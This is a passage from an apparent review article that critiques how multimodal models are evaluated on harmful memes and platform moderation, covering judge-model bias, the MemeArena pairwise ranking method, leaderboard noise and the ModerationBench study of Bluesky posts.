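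Small differences between models are uncertain too, because an automatic judge decided which answers were safe. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can create a difference that doesn't exist. If a is the true share of harmful responses, the measured rate is

measured rate = (share of harmful responses caught) × a + (share of harmless responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − a)

In their example, two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It catches 90% of one model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful responses is 60%. For the other model, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this false difference between the models. Qwen3Guard, the judge in the safety report, comes from the same model family as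 Qwen3-VL, which is another reason to check its errors separately for each model.

The safety report also treats Doubao's 60.5% on MemeSafetyBench as evidence that the model struggles to recognise harm in memes, but the score can't support that conclusion because the written instructions are often harmful by themselves. Most of the models in Lee and colleagues' study refused more than half of these instructions without seeing a meme. Doubao may have missed the harm or recognised it and complied anyway.

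### When a harmful answer shows understanding

Some harmful answers are good evidence that a model understands harmful content. For example, Ma and colleagues mark as unsafe a GPT-5.2 response that analyses how extremists use social media to recruit people. A moderator might want this analysis to recognise a recruitment post, so the response could earn a high mark in a test of understanding even though it counts as a failure in red-teaming.

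It can also be debatable whether a model should refuse a prompt. One of Appen's published examples, filed under disinformation, asks for a persuasive paragraph based on a meme that supports a presidential candidate. The meme contains exaggerations, but many people would consider the paragraph ordinary political writing. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in another study's ten prompts about political activities. Only one of the prompts clearly asked for something the usage policy prohibited, by their reading.

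One reproducible harmful answer from red-teaming proves that a model's safeguards can fail, whatever the overall failure rate. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter the failure, because red-teamers choose their prompts to find failures. It also doesn't show whether the model failed because it misunderstood the content.

Researchers can check whether a provoked failure reflects poor understanding by asking the model about the same content in a separate request, without asking it to do anything harmful. If the model explains the harm correctly, its earlier compliance was probably not a failure of understanding. If it misreads the image, better safety training alone may not fix the problem. If it refuses to answer, its understanding remains unknown. *MTMCS-Bench*, which uses conversations with images, similarly scores whether a model recognises the user's intent separately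 from whether its answers are safe and helpful.

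## MemeArena: ranking models by pairwise comparison

AdamMeme gives each explanation a mark out of ten, and such marks are noisy. An arena instead shows a judge two answers at a time and asks which is better. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *MemeArena*, which much of the AdamMeme team published in October 2025, uses the same format to compare explanations of harmful memes, but with four judge models instead of human voters.

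MemeArena calls its method "unbiased". It argues that people from different backgrounds read the same meme differently, and that any single judge has biases. The method therefore simulates several viewers for each meme and has the judges write a shared guideline before they vote. There is good evidence that the judges then agree with one another, but much weaker evidence that their verdicts are correct.

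### From simulated viewers to a verdict

The test uses 750 harmful memes, a third each from Hateful Memes, MAMI and the two Harm datasets. Each meme goes through four steps:

1. GPT-4o invents three people who might see the meme. One has a highly relevant background, one has a moderately relevant background and one comes across the meme by chance. GPT-4o then writes a task for each viewer.
2. The models under test carry out the tasks. Each answer has one part for background knowledge and another for the reasoning that leads from that knowledge to the harm.
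3. The judges write a guideline. An analysis by one of the judges serves as the first draft. A randomly chosen judge compares the draft with another analysis and merges the best of both into a new draft, and this continues until the pool of analyses runs out.
4. The judges compare two models' answers to the same task, using the guideline as a reference, and choose a winner or declare a tie.

In one published example, the meme is a crude joke about a girlfriend with bulimia. The viewers are a mental health professional who specialises in eating disorders, someone whose friend or relative has one, and someone who knows nothing about them.

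Before giving an overall verdict, the judges assess whether each answer follows the instructions, avoids redundant background, gets the background facts right, reasons from that background, and reaches accurate conclusions about the harm.

The four judges are GPT-4o, Gemini 2, Step-1o and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, all of which are also among the 15 models being ranked. The researchers compared three models' answers to each task, which produced about 5,600 valid comparisons, or roughly 54 for each pair of models.

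### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

A simple count of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Elo ratings, best known from chess, take the opponent's strength into account. If two models have ratings R_a and R_b, the predicted chance that model a wins is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a) / 400))

Gemini 2 has a rating of 1448 and GPT-4o has 1054, a gap of 394 points. Gemini 2 should therefore win about 91% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−394/400)) ≈ 0.91. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change it.

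The traditional Elo method updates the ratings after every match:

new R_a = R_a + K × (S − P)

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one result can move a rating. Because each update starts from the current ratings, the order of the matches affects the final ratings. Suppose two models start at 1000, K is 32, and they play each other twice, winning once each. The winner of the first match rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. The lower-rated model then wins the second match, which moves the ratings by about 17.5 points instead of 16. That model finishes about three points ahead, even though the two have identical records.

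The Bradley-Terry method uses the same formula for P but fits all the ratings at once. It looks for the ratings that make the full set of results most probable, which means maximising

the sum, over all pairs, of W_ab × log P(a beats b)

where W_ab is the number of times model a beat model b. A tie counts as half a win for each. The method uses only the total number of wins for each pairing, so shuffling the matches changes nothing. If two models met 100 times and one won 91, the best-fitting gap would be about 402 points, regardless of when the nine losses came. MemeArena uses this method for its final ratings.

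Both methods describe each model with a single number, so they can't represent a case where model A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, or where one model is better on racist memes and another on political ones. Separate ratings for each type of meme would help with the second problem.

### The ranking of 15 models

| Model | Overall rating | Win rate | Accuracy rating | Redundancy rating |
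|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 (judge) | 1448 | 89.7% | 1445 | 1080 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (judge) | 1308 | 80.0% | 1305 | 1077 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1303 | 79.7% | 1302 | 1101 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 1100 | 60.3% | 1100 | 972 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1094 | 59.0% | 1092 | 1053 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 1054 | 54.2% | 1054 | 1075 |
| Pixtral-124B | 1042 | 53.3% | 1039 | 1034 |
| Step-1o (judge) | 1024 | 51.1% | 1022 | 1050 |
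| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1006 | 49.0% | 1009 | 997 |
| Step-1v | 914 | 38.8% | 914 | 1008 |
| Doubao-Pro | 869 | 34.4% | 867 | 1027 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 819 | 29.1% | 821 | 936 |
| Pixtral-12B | 747 | 22.4% | 749 | 850 |
| Doubao-Lite | 693 | 18.0% | 698 | 936 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 578 | 10.7% | 583 | 804 |

A higher redundancy rating means less unnecessary background. Gemini 2 leads by 140 points, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. As in AdamMeme, larger models were not always better. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B finished far above Pixtral-124B.

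The five criteria provide less information than five separate scores would suggest. Every model's overall rating is within about five points of its accuracy rating, so the overall rating adds almost no information. Redundancy ratings don't follow this pattern, but they have little visible effect on the overall result.

In a later run with four more models, Gemini 2.5 and Seed1.5-VL took the top two places and GPT-4o came eighth. The original 15 models kept their relative order. The researchers write that these two models led on every metric, but in their table, Gemini 2 ranks first for following instructions and Gemini 2.5 ranks only fifth on redundancy.

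### Four guidelines and one measure of agreement

To test whether the shared guideline reduced bias, the researchers had each judge rank the models under four conditions. They compared each ranking with the one produced by the joint vote of all four judges, where 1 means perfect agreement:

| Reference used by the judge | GPT-4o | Gemini 2 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Step-1o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
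| Shared guideline | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Guideline written by people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| The judge's own analysis | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more weight to the top of a ranking. The best model in the joint ranking gets 14 points, the next 13, and so on down to 0. To score a judge's ranking, the researchers divide the points of the model in position p by log₂(p + 1), so the first model's points count in full and the third's count half. They add up the results and divide by the same sum for the joint ranking.

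This formula produces high scores even for bad rankings. With 15 models, a random order would average about 0.81 and a reversed order would score 0.61. Moving the best model to last place and leaving the others in order would still give 0.96. This makes the gap between 0.98 and 0.90 larger than it looks and an average of 0.90 less impressive.

The formula also doesn't fit the researchers' explanation of one of the 0.68 scores. They say the score was low mainly because Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked itself too high and Gemini 2 too low when it used its own analysis as the reference. But under the formula, Qwen would have scored 0.96 even if it had put itself first, Gemini 2 last, and the other models in the correct order. The researchers may have used a common variant of NDCG that gives exponentially more weight to the top places. Under that variant, dropping Gemini 2 to about eleventh would be enough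 to produce 0.68.

Whatever the exact calculation, almost all the benefit of the shared guideline comes from correcting one judge in each of two conditions. The remaining judges average 0.97 both with no guideline (excluding Step-1o) and with their own analyses (excluding Qwen). The guideline seems to protect against an erratic judge, but the other judges hardly needed it.

The comparison with human guidelines is even weaker. Five people wrote guidelines for only 100 memes, which led to 803 comparisons, about eight for each pair of models. The researchers acknowledge that having fewer comparisons makes these rankings less stable. The difference between 0.98 and 0.96 therefore doesn't show that the generated guidelines are better than human ones.

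### Agreement is not accuracy

The larger problem with NDCG here is that its "ideal" ranking comes from the same judges' combined votes. If all four judges always chose the longer answer, they could score a perfect 1 without understanding the memes. A shared guideline also makes the judges more likely to agree, even when the guideline is wrong, because they all check the answers against the same mistake.

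MemeArena uses judges from four model families to reduce shared biases, but it acknowledges that the guidelines rely on what the judges already know, with no outside source to correct a misconception they share. Looking up each meme's background, which the paper suggests for future work, would address this more directly than adding judges.

One published verdict shows how a judge can miss an error despite having a good guideline. The meme compares countries' responses to COVID-19, and the guideline describes China as one of the countries struggling in protective gear while Britain stands by unaffected. LLaVA-NeXT-8B instead wrote that the meme implies China is not affected. The judge called this model's reasoning accurate and preferred Step-1v's answer mainly for its greater detail and better structure. Step-1v's answer may well have been better, but the judge failed to use the guideline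 to catch LLaVA-NeXT-8B's error.

### Judges that are also contestants

When Qwen judged answers using its own analysis as the reference, the result looked like self-preference. Qwen may have scored its own writing higher because of its style, or it may have rewarded the answer closest to the reference. Without a reference, Qwen's agreement with the panel was 0.97, so the reference seems to have caused most of the problem.

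MemeArena has several safeguards against this. A judge can't merge its own analysis into the guideline, and it isn't told which of the two texts is the current draft. The judges see the answers in random order when they vote. But the paper describes no rule that stops a judge from voting on its own answers, and the judges' analyses supply the first drafts of the guidelines.

Gemini and Qwen models took the top four places, and both families had a judge on the panel. Favouritism by those judges can't fully explain this result, because GPT-4o's votes alone produced the same ranking as the joint vote, with Gemini 2 first and GPT-4o itself sixth. Recalculating the ratings without each judge's votes on its own family would show how much favouritism affected the ranking, and would require no new tests.

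MemeArena repeats AdamMeme's caveats that some bias may remain and that many newer models have learned from GPT output. Several judges could therefore share a preference for GPT-like writing, and agreement between them would not reveal it.

### What people thought of the verdicts

Five people aged 24 to 28 rated 50 final guidelines on a three-point scale, giving them an average of 2.50 for soundness and 2.83 for readability. They also looked at drafts from different stages and found that quality fell at first as the judges merged in analyses from weaker models, then recovered and levelled off around the eighth round. The drafts gradually became less concise.

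The most important check compared the panel's verdicts with human ones. The people decided which model had given the better analysis in 50 comparisons, and the panel agreed with them on 34 (68%). GPT-4o agreed on 72%, Gemini 2 and Step-1o on 68%, and Qwen on 64%. With only 50 comparisons, the panel's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 79%. The researchers describe the judgments as "closely aligning with human preferences", which overstates the agreement. But the people disagreed with one another fairly often, so no judge could have matched all of them.

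A second table, covering the same 50 comparisons, is supposed to show that more judges are better:

| Judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2 | 60% |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2 and Qwen | 62% |
| All four | 68% |

GPT-4o's score here is 64% instead of 72%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The full panel did better than GPT-4o alone by two comparisons if 64% is right, and worse by two if 72% is right. Neither result is strong evidence about the value of a panel.

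MemeArena does not use human judgments to compare verdicts made with and without the guideline. This would test the central claim much better than NDCG does, because it could show whether the guideline makes judges agree more with people as well as with one another.

### Tasks that explain the meme

The simulated viewers are meant to test whether a model can see a meme from different perspectives. Human raters found the viewers realistic (2.85 out of 3) and fairly diverse (2.76). But the raters judged whether the viewers were plausible, not whether real people with those backgrounds would read the memes that way. The researchers say they can't guarantee the tasks cover the range of real situations, and that it is hard to measure how much the viewers add. Rerunning the test with one plain question per meme would give some idea of how much they add.

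The viewers also have less influence than the description suggests. In most of the published tasks, the model has to explain the meme's risks to a viewer rather than interpret the meme as that viewer would. The judges then combine the analyses for all three viewers into one guideline, so a reading that matters to only one viewer could disappear, just as a minority vote does in a majority label.

More seriously, the tasks often give away part of the answer. The task for the mental health professional includes an instruction to highlight "how it trivializes bulimia". A model that would have missed this point on its own can take it from the instructions and elaborate. The test is therefore better at measuring whether a model can write a good explanation than whether it can work out the explanation itself.

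GPT-4o's tasks can also mislead models. In another meme, Barack Obama endorses Joe Biden, who replies by thanking "Denzel". The joke is presumably that Biden has mistaken Obama for Denzel Washington, another famous Black man. But the tasks are about how the mix-up could spread confusion or misinformation about political endorsements. A model that gave a more sensible reading might lose points for not following the instructions.

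### A test with no harmless memes

Like AdamMeme and HarmVideoBench, MemeArena has no harmless items, so it can't measure false alarms. The judging instructions penalise unsupported claims about harm, which should discourage wild exaggeration, but every task assumes there are risks to explain.

The researchers' separate detection tests suggest that explaining and judging are quite different skills. Gemini 2 clearly won the arena but ranked 13th of the 15 models by macro F1 on the combined Harm datasets, with a macro F1 of 51% and an accuracy of 61%. The researchers suggest that these memes require step-by-step reasoning, which the detection test may not have encouraged. Gemini 2 may also have drawn the line between harmful and harmless differently from the annotators. Either way, its arena rank would not have predicted how well it classified these memes.

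### GPT-4o's two rankings

GPT-4o came sixth in MemeArena but had the lowest failure rate in AdamMeme. The obvious suspicion is that it did well in AdamMeme because it wrote the references and marked the answers. That may have helped, but the main reason for the difference is simpler. Four of the five models that beat GPT-4o in MemeArena did not take part in AdamMeme. Among the eight models that seem to appear in both tests, GPT-4o comes first in one and second in the other:

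| Model | Place in MemeArena | Place in AdamMeme |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Step-1o | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 5 |
| Step-1v | 5 | 3 |
| Doubao-Pro | 6 | 8 |
| LLaVA-34B | 7 | 4 |
| Doubao-Lite | 8 | 6 |

The tests also measure different things, because AdamMeme's failure rate counts very bad answers, while an arena counts how often a model's answer is better than another model's. Suppose GPT-4o scored 7 out of 10 on every meme, and another model scored 8 on four memes out of five and 3 on the fifth. The other model would fail 20% of the time, and GPT-4o never would, but the other model would win 80% of their comparisons.

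This is unlikely to explain the results for Qwen-VL-Max, the one model on which the two tests really conflict. Its average score in AdamMeme was also far below GPT-4o's, so it did more than give an occasional bad answer. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. MemeArena lists one from January 2025, while Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as an extension of an older Qwen model. The input also differed, because AdamMeme supplied each meme's words separately from the image.

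MemeArena shows that GPT-4o doesn't always put itself first when it writes the reference. When GPT-4o judged the contestants against its own analysis, its ranking agreed closely with the panel's (0.98) and put Gemini 2 far ahead of every other model. This weakens the suspicion that GPT-4o benefited from being the examiner in AdamMeme, but doesn't remove it, because AdamMeme uses a different marking system and had no Gemini models.

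### Publishing only the best attempt

Research on Chatbot Arena has exposed problems that can affect any ranking built from pairwise comparisons. One is selective submission, in which a provider tests many variants and publishes only the best score. That score reflects luck as well as quality. If ten identical models each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 15 points too high on average. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before releasing Llama 4.

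To test this on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a provider that can hide the lower score still benefits from the noise.

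Arena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but in the same paper they also give a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena points out that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the site and several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

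This was probably not a problem for MemeArena's published ranking, because the researchers chose the models themselves. It could become one if companies started using the test. Evaluating a model costs about $12, so a company could try 50 variants for around $600. Because the set of memes is fixed, there would be no new votes to gradually correct a lucky score.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants a provider could have tried before a published lead loses its statistical support. They apply the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed tests. One model's lead over the next lost its support with as few as three variants. But hidden variants mattered for very few of the rankings, because 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be convincing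 even without them.

### Style and substance

People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, so a model's rating can partly reflect presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) adjusted for this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by adding style to the Bradley-Terry calculation, so that the predicted winner depends on the two models' strengths and on differences in length, headings, lists and bold text. They measured the difference in length relative to the combined length, so 20 tokens against 40 counts far more than 500 against 520.

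Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The site has applied the adjustment by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to emojis and emotional tone. The adjustment can also overcorrect, because a longer answer may be better if it contains more useful reasoning, and votes alone don't show whether people preferred the reasoning or the length.

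Replacing people with judge models doesn't solve the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of quality. MemeArena asks its judges to penalise redundant background, but this criterion barely affects the overall ratings. The long, detailed guidelines might even lead judges to prefer answers that cover more points.

Style may therefore be one reason GPT-4o mini finished above GPT-4o. The researchers could test this by adding answer length to the Bradley-Terry calculation, using the answers and verdicts they already have.

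### How certain is sixth place?

MemeArena averages its results over three runs but publishes no margins of error. A rough calculation that treats each comparison as independent gives a standard error of about 20 points for the gap between two models in the middle of the table, so gaps of less than about 40 points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o is 39 points below GPT-4o mini, 12 above Pixtral-124B and 31 above Step-1o, so its true rank could be from about fifth to eighth. Averaging the runs may reduce the uncertainty, but reusing the same memes in many comparisons could increase it.

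Direct comparisons between two similar models provide little information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that when one model wins about 58% of the time, a reliable test needs at least roughly 400 decisive judgments. MemeArena's ratings imply that Qwen-VL-Max should beat GPT-4o about 57% of the time, but MemeArena has only about 54 comparisons per pair. The Bradley-Terry method helps by also using both models' results against the other models, but only if a single number describes each model's strength well.

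In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how fragile such rankings are by searching for the most influential votes. They found that removing just 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, since removing the same number at random would rarely have that effect. Rankings from human votes and from judge models were about equally fragile.

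Gemini 2 leads MemeArena by enough that a few changed verdicts would not matter. Qwen2.5-VL-32B is only five points ahead of Gemini 1.5, which gives it a predicted win rate of just under 51%, and changing a handful of verdicts would probably reverse their order. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) draws a related distinction between whether a gap exceeds the noise and how much of a model's position is due to noise. A model near the top of a close group is more likely than the others to have been lucky, so reporting a tie for second place would be more accurate than naming a runner-up.

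## ModerationBench: testing models on real platform posts

The test sets described so far contain far more harmful content than an ordinary feed, and several contain only harmful content. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) introduced ModerationBench, a set of about 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that includes a random sample of everyday traffic. Bluesky publishes its posts and moderation decisions as open data streams, so the researchers could compare multimodal models with the platform's existing moderation system.

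### Four sets of posts

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (1,000) | Random sample of all posts | 2.7% | Misses and false alarms in ordinary traffic |
| Moderated (1,000) | Posts Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% | Whether a model recognises content that Bluesky already catches |
| Near-moderated (988) | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | Whether a model finds harmful posts that Bluesky missed |
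| Safe (1,000) | Posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities | 0% | False alarms on easy posts |

Bluesky's own score can be compared fairly with the models' scores only on the random set. The way the posts were selected guarantees that Bluesky catches every harmful post in the moderated set and none in the near-moderated set.

Two of the authors labelled every post using Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled disagreements. Working from a written policy makes annotators less likely to apply different ideas of harm, but it also means that scores measure how well models apply Bluesky's policy. A post counts as unsafe if it needs any of nine labels, four of which cover nudity and sexual content. Bluesky allows much of this content as long as it is labelled. The rules given to the models even count a man's underwear showing above his trousers as "sexual".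 Applying such rules correctly is useful to a platform, but it is only partly the same as understanding harmful content.

The random set also mostly tests how well models read text. A dataset card for *ModerationBench* lists only 320 image and video files for its 1,000 posts, and none for the safe set.

### Results on random posts

Each model received Bluesky's policy in its prompt. The counts in this table follow from the published rates.

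| | Harmful posts caught (of 24) | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 19 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini's F1 is nearly three times Bluesky's, but the two made the same number of errors. Gemini missed 8 harmful posts and flagged 13 harmless ones, while Bluesky missed 21 and flagged no harmless ones. F1 puts Gemini far ahead because it doesn't count harmless posts correctly left alone. A program that never flagged anything would make 24 errors, fewer than any of the other three models. The platform has to decide whether Gemini's 13 extra catches are worth its 13 false alarms. Users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025, according to Bluesky (2026).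 At that volume, Gemini's rates would produce about 63,000 correct flags and 51,000 wrong ones every day.

The table has 24 harmful posts, although the annotators found 27 in the full random set. The published scores also fit 24 harmful posts among 988. The researchers probably left out the other three because they did not test the models on video. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), a companion audit, reports that Bluesky caught 6 of the 27, which would give it an F1 of 0.36. Bluesky had apparently caught all three omitted posts, so the F1 of 0.22 makes its system look worse than it was on the full sample.

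### How prevalence changes precision

If r is recall, f is the share of harmless posts that a model wrongly flags, and p is prevalence, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Gemini's recall was 67%, and it flagged 13 of 964 harmless posts, so f is about 1.3%. Keeping both rates fixed and changing only the prevalence gives:

| Share of posts that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
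| 10% | 85% |
| 2.4% (the random set) | 55% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

If we use the full count of 27 harmful posts in 1,000, Gemini's scores would mean that it caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. Its precision on a set where half the posts are harmful would still be about 98%.

The formula assumes that the harmless posts are equally easy in each case, but they aren't. Gemini wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless posts in the random set, roughly 12% in the near-moderated set, and two thirds in the moderated set. Its F1 on the moderated set was still 0.92, but flagging every post in that set would score 0.91.

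Pooling the four sets hides these differences. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. It used a pool of 3,689 ModerationBench posts, 30% of them unsafe, and replaced the images with written descriptions. The better model, Jev, reached an F1 of about 0.80. This score isn't comparable to Gemini's 0.60 because harmful posts were about 12 times as common in the pool as in the random set.

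### How much 24 harmful posts can show

If the 24 posts are a fair sample of the harmful text and image posts on Bluesky, Gemini's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 82%. The range for Bluesky's system is about 4% to 31%. The ranges don't overlap, which is good evidence that Gemini catches more. The four models found between 14 and 16 posts each, so the test gives almost no evidence about which of them catches the most. Measuring a recall of 67% to within five points either way would require about 340 harmful posts, which means labelling around 14,000 randomly chosen posts.

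The labels add more uncertainty. The two annotators agreed well across the whole benchmark (kappa 0.81), but most of the random posts are obviously harmless, and a few disputed ones have a large effect. Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators differed on 31 random posts, more than the 27 they finally judged harmful, so their initial kappa on the random posts alone can't have been higher than about 0.62.

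### Fuller rules or past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues gave the models different amounts of Bluesky's policy. The shortest version had 242 words of label definitions. Longer versions, of up to 3,014 words, added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules and exceptions, or both. With definitions alone, models flagged far more posts than the annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

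These rules only approximate Bluesky's own, because the instructions its human moderators use are not public. For the automated labels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet turn the documentation of Hive, the image classifier that Bluesky uses, into policy points. For rudeness, intolerance and threats, they drew on phrases in Bluesky's transparency report. The rules include exceptions that the annotators also applied, such as allowing strong language that isn't aimed at anyone, so some of the gain may come from telling the models how the annotators would decide. The gain shows that models can use detailed rules, but not that they would match Bluesky's moderators.

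ModerationBench also tested replacing the full policy with examples of Bluesky's past decisions, ten for each label. Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini's F1 was almost unchanged at 0.59. Gemma caught 22 harmful posts instead of 16, but its false alarms rose from 22 to about 48. Running GPT-5.6 Terra on the whole benchmark cost about $2,000 with typical examples, compared with $63 with the full policy.

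Across ten models, false alarms on random posts rose from 13.6% with typical examples to 28.7% when the examples were the past posts most similar to the one under review. The most common false alarm was "rude". The examples may be partly responsible, since Singh and colleagues' annotators agreed with only 51% of Bluesky's "rude" labels. Most models also judged each post in three separate calls, and a flag in any one of them was enough to mark the post unsafe.

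Mazzoni and Failla found that similar examples raised Jev's F1 from 73% to 79%. The examples used the annotators' labels instead of Bluesky's. They also came from the pooled benchmark, so a similar post could be a clue to which of the four sets the new one belonged to.

### A safety model against its base model

Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to screen requests to AI models and the models' answers, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it is based on, reached 0.44. Part of this gap arose because Llama Guard was using its own list of harms. With Bluesky's rules in the prompt, its F1 rose to 0.24. It then caught 12 harmful posts and flagged 62 harmless ones, while Scout caught 20 and flagged 46 harmless ones. Llama Guard is also much smaller, so its safety training may not explain all of the remaining difference.

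Shieldstral, a small safety model designed to accept any policy, caught 23 of the 24 harmful posts but wrongly flagged about 315 harmless ones. The researchers asked it about ten kinds of harm separately and flagged a post if any score reached 0.5, so each harmless post had ten chances to be flagged.

### What a cited rule shows

After the models labelled the moderated posts, Majumdar and colleagues asked them to explain each decision and quote the parts of the policy that supported it. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each cited about half of the policy's 177 rules. The two models tended to cite the same rules when they chose the same label (rank correlation 0.82), but less so when they chose different labels (0.58).

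One post read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat and quoted the rule against promoting violence. Qwen labelled it safe and quoted the protection for provocative political opinion. Both models understood the sentence but applied different rules. A moderator could resolve the disagreement much faster with the quotations than with the labels alone.

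Like other written explanations, the quotations are weak evidence of how the models reached their decisions. Each model had already chosen its label, so some of the difference in quotations follows from the difference in labels. A stronger test would change the policy, as EviSafe changes the evidence. If Qwen relied on the protection for political opinion, deleting that protection should change its label for this post but not for unrelated ones.

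A model may also reach the correct decision by applying the wrong rule. Lu, Wang and colleagues argue in *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) that a moderation decision should depend on which rules apply, how they interact and whether there is enough evidence. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev a version of Facebook's hate speech policy with 41 categories. Jev flagged 98% of the violating sentences but picked the right category for only 28%.

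People sometimes disagree about the right moderation decision. Two of ModerationBench's authors judged which model made the better decision whenever Gemma and Qwen disagreed, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.27). When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, the two authors preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

### Why Bluesky's system misses posts

Singh and colleagues used the delay between a post and its label to work out which decisions were automated. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude", which suggests that software applies the "porn" label and people apply the "rude" label. Bluesky's transparency report confirms this.

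Bluesky's recall is low largely because it leaves insults, intolerance and threats to human moderators, who mostly see only posts that users report. Of the 21 harmful posts it missed in the random sample, 17 needed labels that people apply. All six that it caught had automated labels. The low recall is therefore weak evidence about how well the image classifier works.

To study the classifier's misses, Singh and colleagues took 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled posts with automated labels. They ran these through Hive and through the rules that Bluesky published in 2024 for turning Hive's scores into labels. The rules flagged 47. Annotators judged 36 of the other 289 unsafe. In 22 of those, a relevant score fell below the threshold for a label. The researchers call these near misses, but they include scores as low as 0.55, even though some thresholds are above 0.95. In the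 other 14, Hive detected something for which Bluesky had no rule, such as cleavage or a shirtless man. Bluesky may have chosen not to label such pictures, in which case these 14 posts show a disagreement about policy rather than a failure of detection.

The audit may also miss some of what Bluesky does about rude posts. In October 2025, Bluesky began an experiment that makes toxic replies less visible, and it says daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. An audit that counts only labels would not count replies that were hidden but not labelled.

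### The limits of one platform's policy

The authors acted as annotators, and none of the annotations came from professional moderators. An earlier study by Chou, Naveed and colleagues (2026), which compared seven models on Bluesky posts, also relied on labels from two of its authors. Authors know their project's definitions well, but they may share assumptions that moderators or users wouldn't make.

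The annotators also judged each post without the conversation around it. In Singh and colleagues' sample, they agreed with 91% of Bluesky's labels on original posts but only 72% on replies. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, and it can be hard to tell an insult from a joke without seeing the message it answers. The models didn't see the conversation either, so the benchmark can't measure how well they would use it.

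Bluesky's policy is unusually short, at about 3,000 words compared with more than 26,000 for Meta's, and it allows adult content that other platforms ban. A model that follows it well might struggle with a longer policy or one with different rules. Repeating the test with another platform's rules and professional moderators would be more informative than adding more Bluesky posts.

### Misses, false alarms and confidence in text moderation

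A platform may care much more about misses than about false alarms, or the reverse. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured them separately on about 1,400 text items from seven datasets, half harmful and half harmless. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu compares models with a simple cost formula:

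cost = (1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × λ × miss rate

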